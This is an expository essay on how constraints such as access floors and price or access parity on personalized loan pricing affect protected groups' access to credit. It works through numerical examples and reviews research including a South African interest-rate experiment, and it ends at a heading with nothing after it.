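# Securing access for protected groups by constraining personalized prices

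## How personalized pricing affects who gets a loan

Personalized pricing means quoting customers different prices for the same product based on what the seller knows about them. In consumer lending, the price is mainly the interest rate. An applicant who finds her rate too high goes without the loan, so a lender's rates partly determine who borrows. This matters most for protected groups, such as women or people on low incomes. A group is protected if a law, a regulator or the firm itself has set out to protect its members' chances of getting the product. The group's access, or take-up, is the share of its members who end up with the product. A lender can include an access requirement in the calculation that sets its prices, but the loans may still not reach the people they were meant for.

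Software now does much of this pricing. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) describes data-driven pricing as pervasive in sectors that include loans and insurance. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the practice in August 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). Yet the public knows little about how lenders use it (Gillis, 2025, *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*), so a group could be losing access to loans without anyone outside the lender noticing.

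### From application to interest rate

In *Optimizing Prices for Consumer Credit* (2013), Robert Phillips, who founded a company that sells pricing software to banks, describes the usual order of events. The customer applies, disclosing her finances and the loan she wants. The lender estimates how likely she is to default and how much it would lose if she did, then uses those estimates to decide whether to lend to her. A typical major bank turns down around half of its applicants. If the lender approves her, it sets a rate, which she can accept, decline or, in some markets, negotiate.

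An applicant can miss out on a loan because the lender refuses to make an offer or because the applicant declines it. A lender that looks only at how many offers are accepted will overstate access. Suppose it refuses half of a group's applicants and 60% of the others accept their offers. The acceptance rate is 60%, but access is 30%, because access is the share of all applicants who get a loan.

How does the lender pick the rate? The common method in the United States, at least when Phillips wrote, was risk-based pricing, which charges customers according to what the lender expects them to cost. The lender sorts approved applicants into a handful of risk bands, often five to ten, and computes

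rate = cost of capital + standard margin + allowance for expected losses in the band.

If capital costs 3% and the lender adds the same 4-point margin to both loans, a safe borrower with a loss allowance of 1 point would pay 8%, and a risky borrower with an allowance of 6 points would pay 13%.

Value-based pricing also lets the margin vary, based on how much each customer is willing to pay. Gillis gives a simple example in which two borrowers carry the same credit risk, but the lender quotes one a higher rate because it knows she is more likely to accept it. In practice, outsiders have difficulty telling the two methods apart, since a borrower who is more likely to default may also be willing to pay more, and a high rate could reflect either.

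The evidence suggests that competition often doesn't eliminate above-market margins. Phillips collected the rates that British lenders advertised in October 2012 for the same loan, £5,000 over three years to a 55-year-old with good credit, and the highest was more than three times the lowest. A lender in a market like that can raise its prices substantially without losing all its customers.

### The best single price

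A demand curve describes how many customers a lender loses when it raises its price. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) follows the standard approach, which assumes that every customer has a highest price she would accept. Demand at a given price is then the share of customers whose limit is at least that high, so demand falls as the price rises.

Take an invented lender with two equally large groups of applicants, one on low incomes and one on higher incomes. To keep the arithmetic clean, it approves everybody, so that access depends on price alone. Call the price p, and let it stand for the lender's margin over cost, with expected losses already in the cost. It could be dollars a year on every $100 lent. Take-up in the two groups is:

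- low-income: 0.8 - 0.1p
- higher-income: 1 - 0.05p

At a margin of zero, 80% of low-income applicants and all higher-income applicants would borrow. Each extra dollar of margin lowers the share who borrow by 10 percentage points in the low-income group and 5 in the higher-income group, so the low-income group is more price-sensitive. No low-income applicants borrow once the margin reaches $8, while some higher-income applicants continue to borrow until it reaches $20.

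Price optimization is the search for the price that brings in the most money. Revenue per applicant is the price times the share who accept it, and because p is a margin, this revenue is what remains after the cost of the loans. Suppose first that the lender must set a uniform price, one margin for everybody. The groups are the same size, so average take-up is halfway between the two curves, 0.9 - 0.075p, and revenue per applicant is

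p × (0.9 - 0.075p) = 0.9p - 0.075p².

Raising the price p slightly changes revenue per applicant at a rate of 0.9 - 0.15p. The lender gains by charging more while this rate is positive, so revenue peaks at p = 6, where the rate reaches zero. At that price, 20% of low-income applicants and 70% of higher-income applicants borrow. Average take-up is 45%, so revenue is 6 × 0.45 = 2.70 per applicant.

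The lender could also charge more than 8, at which point no one in the low-income group borrows, and serve only the other applicants. The best price for that group alone is 10, at which half of them borrow. Since they are half of all applicants, this yields 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.50 per applicant, slightly less than the lender earns at 6. If low-income applicants made up less than about 38% of the total, the lender would earn more at 10, and under a uniform price none of them would get a loan.

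### What separate prices do

The lender can now set a separate price for each group. This is group-based pricing because it uses group membership directly, which may or may not be legal. These prices are unconstrained because their results don't have to meet any requirement.

For the low-income group, revenue per applicant at price p is 0.8p - 0.1p². It changes at a rate of 0.8 - 0.2p as the price rises, so it peaks at p = 4. At that price, access is 40% and revenue is 4 × 0.4 = 1.60 per applicant. For the higher-income group, revenue per applicant is p - 0.05p², which changes at a rate of 1 - 0.1p and peaks at p = 10. At that price, access is 50% and revenue is 5.00 per applicant. Averaged over both groups, the lender earns 3.30 per applicant.

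| | Low-income price | Higher-income price | Low-income access | Higher-income access | Revenue per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 6 | 6 | 20% | 70% | 2.70 |
| Separate group prices | 4 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 3.30 |

With personalized pricing, low-income access doubles and the lender earns 22% more. This is the best argument for personalized pricing. According to Nordqvist's summary of his testimony for the Senate hearing, Z. John Zhang, a marketing professor at Wharton, argued that lower prices for price-sensitive customers can reach people whom a single price would shut out. Kallus and Zhou (2021) call this "pricing people into the market" in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*.

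Charging separate prices leaves the total number of loans unchanged. With 100 applicants in each group, the uniform price produces 20 + 70 = 90 loans, and the separate prices produce 40 + 50 = 90. (The total always stays the same if demand curves are straight lines and both groups were borrowing at the uniform price.) Twenty loans move from the higher-income group to the lower-income group, and the higher-income borrowers who remain pay 10 instead of 6.

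Economists measure the effect on buyers by consumer surplus, the most buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. In the example, it rises from 0.20 to 0.80 per low-income applicant and falls from 4.90 to 2.50 per higher-income applicant. On average, applicants lose 0.90, which is more than the 0.60 the lender gains. Someone who cares mainly about access for poorer people may well think it is worth that overall loss.

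Nobody loses from personalized pricing when the low-income group is small. The uniform price would then have been 10, so separate prices let low-income borrowers get loans at 4 while everyone else pays the same as before. How good personalization looks therefore depends heavily on how bad the uniform price was for the group in question.

### Why the gain is not guaranteed

The lender in the example doubled low-income access as a by-product of seeking revenue. For any straight-line demand curve a - bp, the revenue-maximizing price is a/(2b) and the resulting access is a/2. Elmachtoub and colleagues derive the same formula with an added term for cost. Low-income access was 40%, half of the 80% of the group who would borrow at a zero margin. If only 50% had been willing to borrow at that margin, access would have been 25%, and the lender would have had no reason to raise it.

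Personalized pricing can also reduce low-income applicants' access to loans. If the labels on the two curves are swapped, so that low-income applicants are the ones who tolerate high prices, moving from a uniform price to separate prices raises their price from 6 to 10 and cuts their access from 70% to 50%. The optimization is the same as before, and the lender still earns 3.30.

Kallus and Zhou reason that the groups willing to pay more are usually the ones with more money. That is surely true of opera tickets, but Gillis thinks it is probably false of loans. A household without savings can't choose to pay cash, so it may accept a rate that a richer household would refuse. Borrowers who know less about credit, or who expect little from shopping around, also tend to take the first offer. Gillis cites a mortgage study by Neil Bhutta, Andreas Fuster and Aurel Hizmo, which compared similar borrowers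 with similar loans and found a gap of 0.54 percentage points between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of the rates they paid, or about $6,500 on a $250,000 loan. The spread was widest among people with low credit scores. Phillips, writing from the lenders' side, likewise reports that riskier customers tend to be less sensitive to price.

This evidence is stronger on prices than on access. A borrower who overpays because she didn't compare offers still has her loan, and the mortgage study offers little evidence about people who saw their rate and gave up. But the evidence is enough to undermine any general presumption that personalized rates help the poor. Cohen and colleagues warn that a protected group that values a product highly may face higher prices, while one that values it less may have less access to it. A lender would have to find out which applies to its own applicants, and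 the answer for mortgages may not hold for small loans.

### Adding a requirement to the calculation

If access matters in its own right, then, the lender has to require it when setting prices. It can do this with a constraint, which is a condition the prices must satisfy. The lender still seeks the highest revenue, but only among prices that meet the condition.

A legal ceiling on interest rates is the familiar example of a price constraint. In the original example, a cap of 8 on the margin lowers the price for higher-income applicants from 10 to 8, raises their access from 50% to 60%, and reduces revenue from each of them from 5.00 to 4.80. A constraint lowers revenue only when the lender would otherwise have broken it, so the cap doesn't affect revenue from low-income applicants, whose price of 4 was already below it.

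Lenders add plenty of constraints for reasons of their own. Phillips lists limits on how far a rate may move from the last one, and rules that safer borrowers should not pay more than riskier ones for the same loan. The most useful for the present purpose is a minimum volume. A bank may want the highest profit it can get so long as lending to certain kinds of customer doesn't fall below a set amount. It divides its customers into pricing segments, each a combination of product, customer type and sales channel with its own rate, and requires that

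the sum, over the chosen segments, of (approved applicants × share accepting at the segment's rate) ≥ minimum number of loans.

An access floor is a requirement that a group's access be at least a stated level. A lender can impose one for a protected group by choosing that group's segments and setting the minimum as a fraction of all the group's applicants, including those it turned down. Banks have wanted the same inequality for the sake of market share, and Phillips says that constraints of this sort are straightforward to implement. A lender with modern pricing software therefore probably has most of what it needs.

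Kallus and Zhou formulated a floor of this kind for personalized prices in general, where the price can depend on anything the seller knows about the customer. In their results for small loans, personalized rates raised estimated take-up among women and low-income borrowers, but the optimization had no such floor. They wrote that stronger guarantees about who benefits "may be possible" with further constraints on the optimization.

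The proposal to secure protected groups' access to loans by constraining personalized prices doesn't settle what level of access to guarantee or how much the guarantee would cost the lender. The constraint also relies on the lender's estimate of the share of applicants who will accept a loan at each rate. A floor of 50% requires the lender to choose prices at which its model predicts that at least half the group will borrow, but the actual share may differ.

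## Choosing what to guarantee: equal prices, equal access or a minimum level

Instead of an access floor, a lender could promise a protected group the same prices as everyone else, or the same access. These two promises can have opposite effects. In the running example, equal prices cut low-income access in half, while equal access raises it.

### Definitions

Let group 1 be the protected group and group 2 everyone else. Write P for the average price the lender quotes a group, A for the group's access, and S for its average consumer surplus, counting zero for applicants who don't borrow. Let t be the largest gap that the lender or regulator will tolerate. Then:

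- price parity: |P₁ - P₂| ≤ t
- access parity: |A₁ - A₂| ≤ t
- surplus parity: |S₁ - S₂| ≤ t
- access floor: A₁ ≥ f, where f is the stated level

The three parity requirements compare groups, so a lender can meet them by changing outcomes for either group. It can meet the minimum level only by serving enough of group 1.

The version of price parity above, which compares average prices, is the weakest of several. Kallus and Zhou also define a version for the whole distribution, in which the same share of each group must face each price, and a conditional version, in which two people with the same data get the same price regardless of group. Conditional parity doesn't guarantee equal averages. A lender that prices by postcode may treat everyone within a postcode identically and still charge one group more on average, because the groups live in different places. Kallus and Zhou consider conditional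 parity the relevant kind for lending and insurance, where customers differ in risk, and average parity the relevant kind for consumer goods. They list access as a concern in both settings. *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) instead requires that similar individuals face similar prices, without reference to groups.

Max-min requirements protect the worst-off group. Researchers often call them Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Elmachtoub and colleagues express the idea as two constraints. One caps the price any group pays, much like a legal cap on what patients pay for insulin. The other sets an access floor, or minimum level of access, for every group. This floor helps the group with the least access, which may not be the group the lender set out to protect.

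A floor on a group's average access lets the lender choose which members it reaches. Suppose half of the low-income applicants live in a city, where take-up is 1 - 0.1p, and half in the countryside, where it is 0.6 - 0.1p. Their average take-up is 0.8 - 0.1p, as in the running example. If the lender could set a separate price for each half, it would charge 5 in the city and 3 in the countryside, giving access of 50% and 30%. If it must raise the group's average to 50%, it loses the least profit by cutting both prices by 1. Access then rises to 60% in the city but only 40% in the countryside.

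A floor of 50% for each half would leave the city price at 5 and push the rural price down to 1. This costs the lender twice as much revenue as the floor on the average. A floor for a single person can only require that her estimated chance of accepting the rate the lender quotes her be at least, say, 50%. If her chance were 40% at a margin of zero, the lender would have to lend to her at a loss. Floors for individuals therefore become expensive quickly, but floors for groups tend to miss the members who are hardest to reach.

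### What each requirement does to the same lender

In the running example, price parity with no tolerated gap brings back the uniform price of 6. Low-income applicants pay 6 instead of 4, and their access falls from 40% to 20%.

For access parity, call the common level of access A. To get there, the lender must charge low-income applicants 8 - 10A and higher-income applicants 20 - 20A. Its revenue from one applicant in each group is

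A(8 - 10A) + A(20 - 20A) = 28A - 30A²,

which peaks at A = 28/60, or 46.7%. The prices are 3.33 and 10.67.

The table adds surplus parity and a floor of 50% for the low-income group. Welfare is revenue plus consumer surplus. Welfare and revenue are both per applicant, averaged over the two groups.

| Requirement | Low-income price | Higher-income price | Low-income access | Higher-income access | Revenue | Welfare |
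|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 3.30 | 4.95 |
| Price parity | 6 | 6 | 20% | 70% | 2.70 | 5.25 |
| Access parity | 3.33 | 10.67 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 3.27 | 4.90 |
| Surplus parity | 2.46 | 12.17 | 55.4% | 39.1% | 3.06 | 4.60 |
| Access floor of 50% | 3 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 3.25 | 5.13 |

Under access parity, the lender closes the whole 10-point gap by raising low-income access 6.7 points and lowering higher-income access 3.3 points. The second change helps nobody in the low-income group, but the lender makes it because closing the gap from both ends costs less than closing it from one. Meeting an equality requirement by making the better-off group worse off is called leveling down. Price parity also levels down, but there the better-off group was the low-income one, because it had been paying less.

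A floor avoids both results. If the lender only had to keep low-income access at or above 46.7%, it would charge that group 3.33, as under access parity, and leave the other price at 10. Compared with parity, the lender would earn slightly more revenue (3.28), the higher-income group would be better off, and the low-income group would be equally well off. A floor of 50% happens to equalize access too, by raising only the low-income group's access, and it reduces the lender's revenue slightly more than parity does.

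Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in software that makes yes-or-no decisions. On a standard test dataset, forcing equal rates of favorable decisions raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. When they instead set a minimum rate for each group, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, which didn't change. Reaching a given degree of equality this way typically reduced accuracy more, because the software could no longer narrow the gap partly by lowering the rate for men.

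### Why a lender can't promise everything

Cohen and colleagues showed that a lender usually can't promise both equal prices and equal access. They compared two groups on four measures: price, the share who buy, average surplus, and no-purchase valuation, which is the average valuation of people who don't buy. A person's valuation is the highest price she would accept. Even if the same share of each group goes without, Cohen and colleagues count the harm as greater in the group whose non-buyers were willing to pay more.

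They first proved that no pricing policy can equalize all four measures when the groups value the product differently on average. For any group facing a single price,

average valuation = (share who don't buy × their average valuation) + average surplus + (price × share who buy).

If the two groups match on all four measures, every term on the right is the same for both, so their average valuations must be the same. This contradicts the assumption.

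Ruling out pairs of measures takes stronger assumptions about demand. If demand falls exponentially with price, at different rates in the two groups, no two of the measures can both be equal across the groups at positive prices. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum that differs by group, the only two measures that can be equalized together are price and no-purchase valuation. At equal prices, those who don't buy have valuations spread evenly between zero and the price, so their average valuation is half the price in both groups.

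A seller can offer equal prices and equal access together only if the two groups' demand curves cross at a positive price. In the running example, 0.8 - 0.1p equals 1 - 0.05p only at p = -4, so no positive price gives both groups the same access. Cohen and colleagues construct a pair of curves that do cross, where a single price produces equal access. A lender's own customers are unlikely to have such demand curves, and even less likely to have ones that cross at a price the lender would accept.

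### Why total welfare can mislead

Cohen and colleagues also asked what each requirement does to total welfare. They used a dial, α, that runs from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (full equality). The rule is

gap allowed = (1 - α) × gap at the unconstrained prices.

Elmachtoub and colleagues found that, with linear demand, a little price parity raises welfare and a lot may lower it, while any amount of access parity lowers it. They explain that the group paying the higher price also has greater access, so closing the price gap lowers that group's price, while closing the access gap raises it.

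In the running example, full price parity raises welfare and access parity lowers it. Each loan adds to welfare the most the borrower would have paid for it, minus its cost. With 100 applicants in each group, full price parity takes away 20 loans from low-income applicants who valued them at between 4 and 6, or 5 on average. It creates 20 loans for higher-income applicants who value them at between 6 and 10, or 8 on average. The net gain is 20 × 8 - 20 × 5 = 60, or 0.30 per applicant. Access parity creates 6.7 low-income loans worth about 3.7 each and removes 3.3 higher-income loans worth about 10.3 each, so welfare falls by 0.05 per applicant even though the number of loans rises.

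Moving slightly toward price parity costs the lender little because revenue is nearly flat around the price that maximizes it. Requiring the lender to narrow the price gap from 6 to 5 lowers its revenue by less than 0.02 per applicant and raises welfare by about 0.09. Closing the gap entirely lowers revenue by 0.60 and raises welfare by 0.30.

Strict limits on the price gap can backfire because the lender can comply by pricing out one group. Suppose only 30% of applicants have low incomes. If the lender may keep a price gap of 0.6, it charges 6.91 and 7.51, and 11% of low-income applicants borrow. Welfare is 6.26 per applicant, up from 5.97 without the rule. If the lender must charge both groups the same price, it earns more by charging everyone 10. Then no low-income applicants borrow, higher-income borrowers pay what they paid before the rule, and welfare falls to 5.25. Cohen and colleagues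 point out that the best and worst limits can be this close together. They found that the lender prices out the low-value group under looser limits when that group is small or values the product much less than the other group does.

Surplus parity also lowers welfare in their model, for much the same reason as access parity. Equalizing no-purchase valuation does best on total welfare. Welfare always rises under this requirement, even when it shuts out the poorer, low-value group completely. Once nobody in that group buys, the average valuation of its non-buyers can't rise any further, so the seller can narrow the gap only by cutting the other group's price.

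These results depend partly on the shape of demand. In numerical tests with exponential and logistic demand curves, Cohen and colleagues found that access parity still lowered welfare, but with a third type of curve it could raise or lower welfare.

The larger problem is that this measure of welfare counts a dollar the same whoever has it. A low-income applicant who would pay at most 4 for a loan may need it as badly as a richer one who would pay 10. In the example, price parity raised welfare by moving loans from low-income applicants to richer ones. Anyone who wants poorer people to have access therefore has reason to distrust the measure, at least for choosing between guarantees.

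### Equal prices for groups, no loan for some members

So far each group has faced one price. A lender with detailed data can vary prices within groups, so price parity must then cover the whole distribution of prices. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, studied a seller that knows the most each customer would pay. The seller must quote both groups the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve.

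They showed that the seller's problem is a matching problem. The seller pairs each customer in one group with a customer in the other and quotes both the same price, so the two groups face the same distribution of prices. For each pair, the seller charges either the lower valuation and sells to both customers, or the higher valuation and sells to one. If the groups are the same size and valuations are measured net of cost, selling to both is more profitable when the lower valuation is more than half the higher.

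Suppose four applicants have equal risk. The two in the low-value group would pay at most 2 and 9, and the two in the high-value group at most 10 and 20. If the lender pairs 2 with 10 and 9 with 20, it earns the most, 30, by charging each pair the higher of its two valuations. If it pairs 2 with 20 and 9 with 10, it can earn 20 + 18 = 38 by charging the first pair 20 and the second pair 9.

| Group | Most she would pay | No requirement | Equal price distributions | Equal outcomes |
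|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | 2 | pays 2 | quoted 20, no loan | pays 2 |
| Low-value | 9 | pays 9 | pays 9 | pays 9 |
| High-value | 10 | pays 10 | pays 9 | pays 2 |
| High-value | 20 | pays 20 | pays 20 | pays 9 |
| **Lender's revenue** | | 41 | 38 | 22 |

Under equal price distributions, the lender complies by giving each group one quote of 9 and one of 20. Quoting the applicant who would pay 2 a price she will never accept lets the lender charge 20 to someone in the other group. Without the rule, she would have had a loan. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, because these quotes are the most profitable way to satisfy the constraint.

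In the full model, Strack and Yang found that the seller excludes low-value customers, takes all the surplus of high-value ones, and leaves some surplus to those in the middle. Low-value members of either group can lose out. Which group gains more on average depends on what the members of each would pay and on the groups' sizes, since the seller tailors its prices more closely to the larger group.

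Strack and Yang also considered a stricter rule, under which the groups must match in who ends up buying and at what price. The seller's most profitable response is to pair customers from the two groups by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and charge each pair the lower valuation. In the example, all four applicants now borrow. The high-value applicants' combined surplus rises from 1 to 19, while the low-value applicants pay the most they are willing to pay. In the full model, the low-value group's surplus falls, because some of its members had been paying less than their limit under the looser rule. Strack and Yang warn that stricter protection may therefore harm a disadvantaged group. The stricter rule is better for access, though, since everyone in the low-value group who would pay more than the cost of the loan gets it, albeit at the highest price they would accept.

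Their seller has no competitors and knows what every customer would pay, which no lender does. When they let the seller observe only a noisy signal of what customers would pay, the best policy kept the same shape in the case they solved. With poor data, a lender would find it harder to pick out suitable pairs, so the exclusion might be less precise, but there is no obvious reason to think it would disappear.

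### The case for parity and the case for floors

The simplest argument for price parity is that people with the same risk should pay the same price. Many people accept this principle, and it has political support. Hepner (2026), who has worked on legislation against individually targeted prices, told the US Senate that versions of such legislation had come up in dozens of local, state and federal jurisdictions. The objection is that equal prices aren't equally affordable. The low-income applicants in the running example would probably oppose parity, because it raises their price from 4 to 6.

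Customers may also resent paying more than people they know. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models customers who compare their price with the average among their contacts. They buy less if their price is above that average and somewhat more if it is below. Personalized prices might therefore earn a lender less than it would predict from its demand curves. But customers in the model compare themselves with individuals, and two neighbors can pay very different rates even when their groups pay the same on average. Resentment is therefore a reason to keep everyone's prices similar, but only a weak reason to seek parity between groups.

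Price parity is also easier to audit than access. An outsider can check it with a list of quotes, risk scores and group labels, whereas checking access also requires a record of everyone who applied, including those the lender refused and those who walked away. Strack and Yang cite a 2015 White House report that describes testing for a link between prices and race or gender as often straightforward. But their own result shows that passing such a test doesn't guarantee access. The lender with four applicants would pass while quoting one of them ten times what she could pay, so an auditor who cares about access has to count loans.

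Access parity escapes that objection, and it gives people a natural standard, that no group should get fewer loans than another. Its weakness is that it can be met by leveling down, which means reducing the better-off group's access. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that leveling down harms that group without helping anyone and can signal contempt for the group that asked for equality. They cite Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. They accept leveling down in some cases, for example when a scarce good has to be shared out and one group holds an entrenched advantage. A lender with a fixed pot of money might be in that position, because each loan to one group would be a loan denied to the other. The lender in the running example isn't, because raising the higher-income price to 10.67 frees up nothing for anyone else.

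A floor guarantees access directly, and a lender can't meet it by turning other people away. But someone has to pick the number, and there is no obvious reason to choose 50% over 45% or 60%. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that the right minimum isn't self-evident. They see having to argue about it as an advantage, because a parity rule lets its designers avoid asking how much harm is acceptable. That seems right, but only if the argument takes place, and a lender that sets its own floor can avoid it by choosing one it already meets.

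The more serious objection is that a group can have good access and still overpay. If we swap the labels on the two demand curves, half of the low-income applicants borrow at a price of 10, so a floor of 50% changes nothing. Price parity would bring back the price of 6, at which 70% of them borrow. The mortgage evidence that Gillis cites looks more like this case than the original one. A lender therefore needs to know whether a group lacks loans or pays too much for them before it decides what to guarantee.

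Surplus parity would in principle cover both problems, since it counts access and price together. But a lender sees only whether a customer accepts, not how much more she would have paid, so Kallus and Zhou leave surplus out of their definitions. A seller can also satisfy surplus parity without benefiting either group. As Strack and Yang note, charging every customer the most she would pay leaves both groups with zero surplus.

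| Aim | Guarantee that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More loans for a protected group | Access floor for that group | Doesn't stop the group from overpaying |
| No group left far behind | Access floor for every group (max-min) | May direct help to a group nobody set out to protect |
| Loans for the hardest-to-reach members | Access floor for each subgroup or person | Can require lending at a loss |
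| Equal shares of each group borrowing | Access parity | The lender can comply by leveling down |
| A group no longer overpaying | Price cap or price parity | Price parity can shut out a price-sensitive group |
| Equal treatment of people with equal risk | Equal price distributions at equal cost | The lender can comply with quotes that some people can't accept |
| Equal benefit from borrowing | Surplus parity | Hard to measure, and zero for everyone satisfies it |

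## Measuring demand before adding a constraint

To meet an access floor, a lender has to know how applicants would respond to prices it hasn't charged. Suppose the lender in the running example charges low-income applicants 4, at which 40% of them borrow, and wants to raise their access to 50%. If their take-up at price p is 0.8 - 0.1p, a price of 3 is low enough. But if take-up is 0.6 - 0.05p, it is also 40% at a price of 4, and then a price of 3 raises access only to 45%, so the lender would have to charge 2. The lender can't tell from its records which formula is right, because they contain only one price for this group.

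### Why past prices mislead

Most lenders have charged many different prices, but they chose those prices for reasons related to demand. In the running example with separate prices, 40% of low-income applicants borrow at 4 and 50% of higher-income applicants borrow at 10. An analyst who ignored the groups and drew a line through those two points would conclude that take-up rises by 1.7 percentage points with each extra dollar of margin, when it actually falls in both groups.

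Risk-based pricing causes the same problem, because the risky borrowers who face high rates may accept them more readily than safe borrowers accept low ones. Bargaining adds to the problem, because a loan officer has reason to save discounts for the applicants who seem least likely to accept. In both cases the analyst will underestimate how many customers a price cut would win, and the lender will think an access floor costs more than it does. Adjusting for credit scores and income helps, but the analyst can't adjust for a rival's offer that the lender never recorded.

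### Letting chance set the price

The lender can solve this by setting each applicant's rate at random within each risk band, so that applicants quoted a high rate differ only by chance from those quoted a low one. Suppose it quotes $3 to half of its low-income applicants and $5 to the rest, and 50% borrow at $3 and 30% at $5. Take-up then falls by 10 percentage points per dollar, and the lender can rule out the flatter curve.

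While the test runs, revenue per low-income applicant is 1.50 at either price, about 6% below the 1.60 earned at the best price of 4. Testing prices of 2 and 6 instead would measure the slope more precisely, but revenue would be 25% lower than at the best price.

A protected group is often smaller than the rest of the market, so the lender's estimate of its demand will be rougher. Collecting more data on the smaller group is a better remedy than requiring the demand model to be equally accurate for every group. Elmachtoub and colleagues found that the lender can meet that requirement in two ways, with opposite effects on buyers. To match the larger error, it can overestimate the other group's price sensitivity and charge that group too little, or underestimate it and charge too much.

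### Trying out a new pricing rule on old data

A lender can also use a finished experiment to estimate what a different pricing rule would have done. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule that assigns a price to each customer. The lender looks at the customers who happened to receive the price that the new rule would have given them.

The lender's experiment included 1,000 of the low-income applicants from the earlier example, half in the city (take-up 1 - 0.1p) and half in the countryside (0.6 - 0.1p). The lender quoted 5 to a random 80% of them and 3 to the other 20%. It now wants to know what access would be if it charged 5 in the city and 3 in the countryside. In the city, 400 applicants were quoted 5, and 200 of them borrowed. In the countryside, 100 were quoted 3, and 30 borrowed.

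That makes 230 borrowers among 500 matching applicants, or 46%. The figure is too high, because city applicants make up four fifths of the matches but only half of the group. To correct for this, the lender divides each count by the probability of drawing that price:

estimated access = (200 / 0.8 + 30 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 40%.

This is the right answer, since access would be 50% in the city and 30% in the countryside.

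The method can't evaluate prices that the lender never tried, and it becomes imprecise when few customers match. The usual alternative is to fit a demand model to the experiment and average its predictions over all customers. This uses all the data but gives wrong estimates if the model assumes the wrong shape for demand. Analysts often combine the two by using the matching customers to correct the model's predictions. With any of these methods, a lender that tests hundreds of rules and keeps the one with the best result will be choosing partly on luck, so it should check that rule on customers it had set aside.

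### An experiment with interest rates

*Credit Elasticities in Less-Developed Economies* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reported an experiment of this kind with a for-profit lender in South Africa. Almost all of the lender's clients were working poor. The median loan was 1,000 rand, then about $150, and nine in ten loans ran for four months. The standard rate was 7.75%, 9.75% or 11.75% a month, depending on the client's risk category. Most clients were in the highest-risk category, and their loans cost about 200% a year.

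In 2003 the lender wrote to 58,168 former clients who had borrowed within the past two years, were in good standing and had no current loan with it. Each letter offered a rate between 3.25% and 14.75% a month, which the lender had drawn at random within the client's risk category. The offer expired after two to six weeks. At the lender's request, 96% of the offers were below the client's standard rate, by 3.1 percentage points on average, and only about 1% were above it. Loan officers had to use the standard rates when judging applications, so a low offered rate couldn't make approval easier.

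Karlan and Zinman analyzed 53,810 clients after dropping undelivered letters and some unusual offers. Of these clients, 4,540 (8.4%) applied before the deadline. The lender approved 3,887 applicants, all of whom took a loan.

Access measured as a share of applicants was 86% and didn't depend on the rate, because the clients who disliked their rate had never applied. A floor on that share would therefore not have limited prices. A lender that tells people their rate before they apply has to measure access as a share of everyone who received an offer, as Karlan and Zinman did.

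At or below the standard rates, each extra percentage point on the monthly rate reduced the share of clients who applied by about 0.3 percentage points. Cutting the rate from 11.75% to 3.25% would have raised that share by only 2.6 points.

The elasticity of take-up, its percentage change when the price rises by 1%, was -0.28 here. Above the standard rates it was -3.3, though that estimate comes from only 632 offers. Karlan and Zinman found little evidence that clients with high offers had borrowed from other financial institutions or waited for the offer to lapse. They thought it more likely that these clients objected to paying more than usual, or turned to friends, family or moneylenders.

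An elasticity of -1 is the dividing line for a seller that wants revenue. If the elasticity is stronger than that, a 1% price cut brings in more than 1% more buyers, and the cut pays for itself. In the running example, at the uniform price of 6, the elasticity is -3 for low-income applicants and about -0.4 for the others. That is why the lender lowers one price and raises the other as soon as it can separate them. (The price in that example is a margin. An elasticity measured on the full interest rate, as in South Africa, makes a cut look more attractive than it is, because the lender still has to cover its costs.)

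By this test, the South African lender had no reason to raise or lower its rates. Karlan and Zinman reached the same conclusion with a calculation that also counted the better repayment they found at lower rates.

### Women and low-income borrowers

The experiment also shows how the response varied by gender and income. "Low-income" here means below the median income of the lender's clients, so the comparison is between poor clients and somewhat less poor ones.

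| Clients | Elasticity of applying | Elasticity of amount borrowed (non-borrowers count as zero) | Elasticity of loan size among borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | -0.28 | -0.32 | -0.13 |
| Women | -0.33 | -0.40 | -0.14 |
| Low-income | -0.32 | -0.40 | -0.21 |
| Low-income women | -0.32 | -0.51 | -0.17 |

Women and poorer clients appear slightly more price-sensitive, but the differences in who applied are small enough to be due to chance. An extra percentage point on the monthly rate reduced the share of women applying by 0.36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The figure for men works out at roughly 0.23, just inside that margin. Karlan and Zinman report no difference in price sensitivity by income in their introduction, but later call women and poorer clients slightly more sensitive than average.

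Even if the differences are real, they are too small to justify a discount for any group. Women's elasticity of -0.33 is far from -1, so a lender seeking revenue would have kept them at the standard rate too. The measured response may be too low, since only about half of the clients whom the lender reached by phone said they had read their letters, but doubling the figure for women still gives only -0.66. Using one-off offers also biases the estimate the other way, because competitors might have matched permanent cuts and taken back some of the new business.

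Judging by Karlan and Zinman's figures, using lower rates to reach more women and poor borrowers would have cost the lender a lot for each extra loan, although they argued that the cost would be very low. Each one-point cut won about 3 extra clients per 1,000 offers and, after accounting for better repayment, cost the lender 1.7 rand (25 cents) per offer. They describe this at one point as the loss on each additional loan, but they calculated it as the loss on each client who receives an offer. A thousand offers therefore cost 1,700 rand and produced three extra loans, at about 570 rand ($80) each, more than half of the median loan. Most of the money goes to people who would have borrowed anyway, which is the usual problem with cutting prices to widen access when demand responds so little to price.

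The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Everyone in it had borrowed from the same lender before, while the people an access floor is meant for have often never had a loan. A lender today would need to run an experiment on its own applicants.

### Personalized rates from the same experiment

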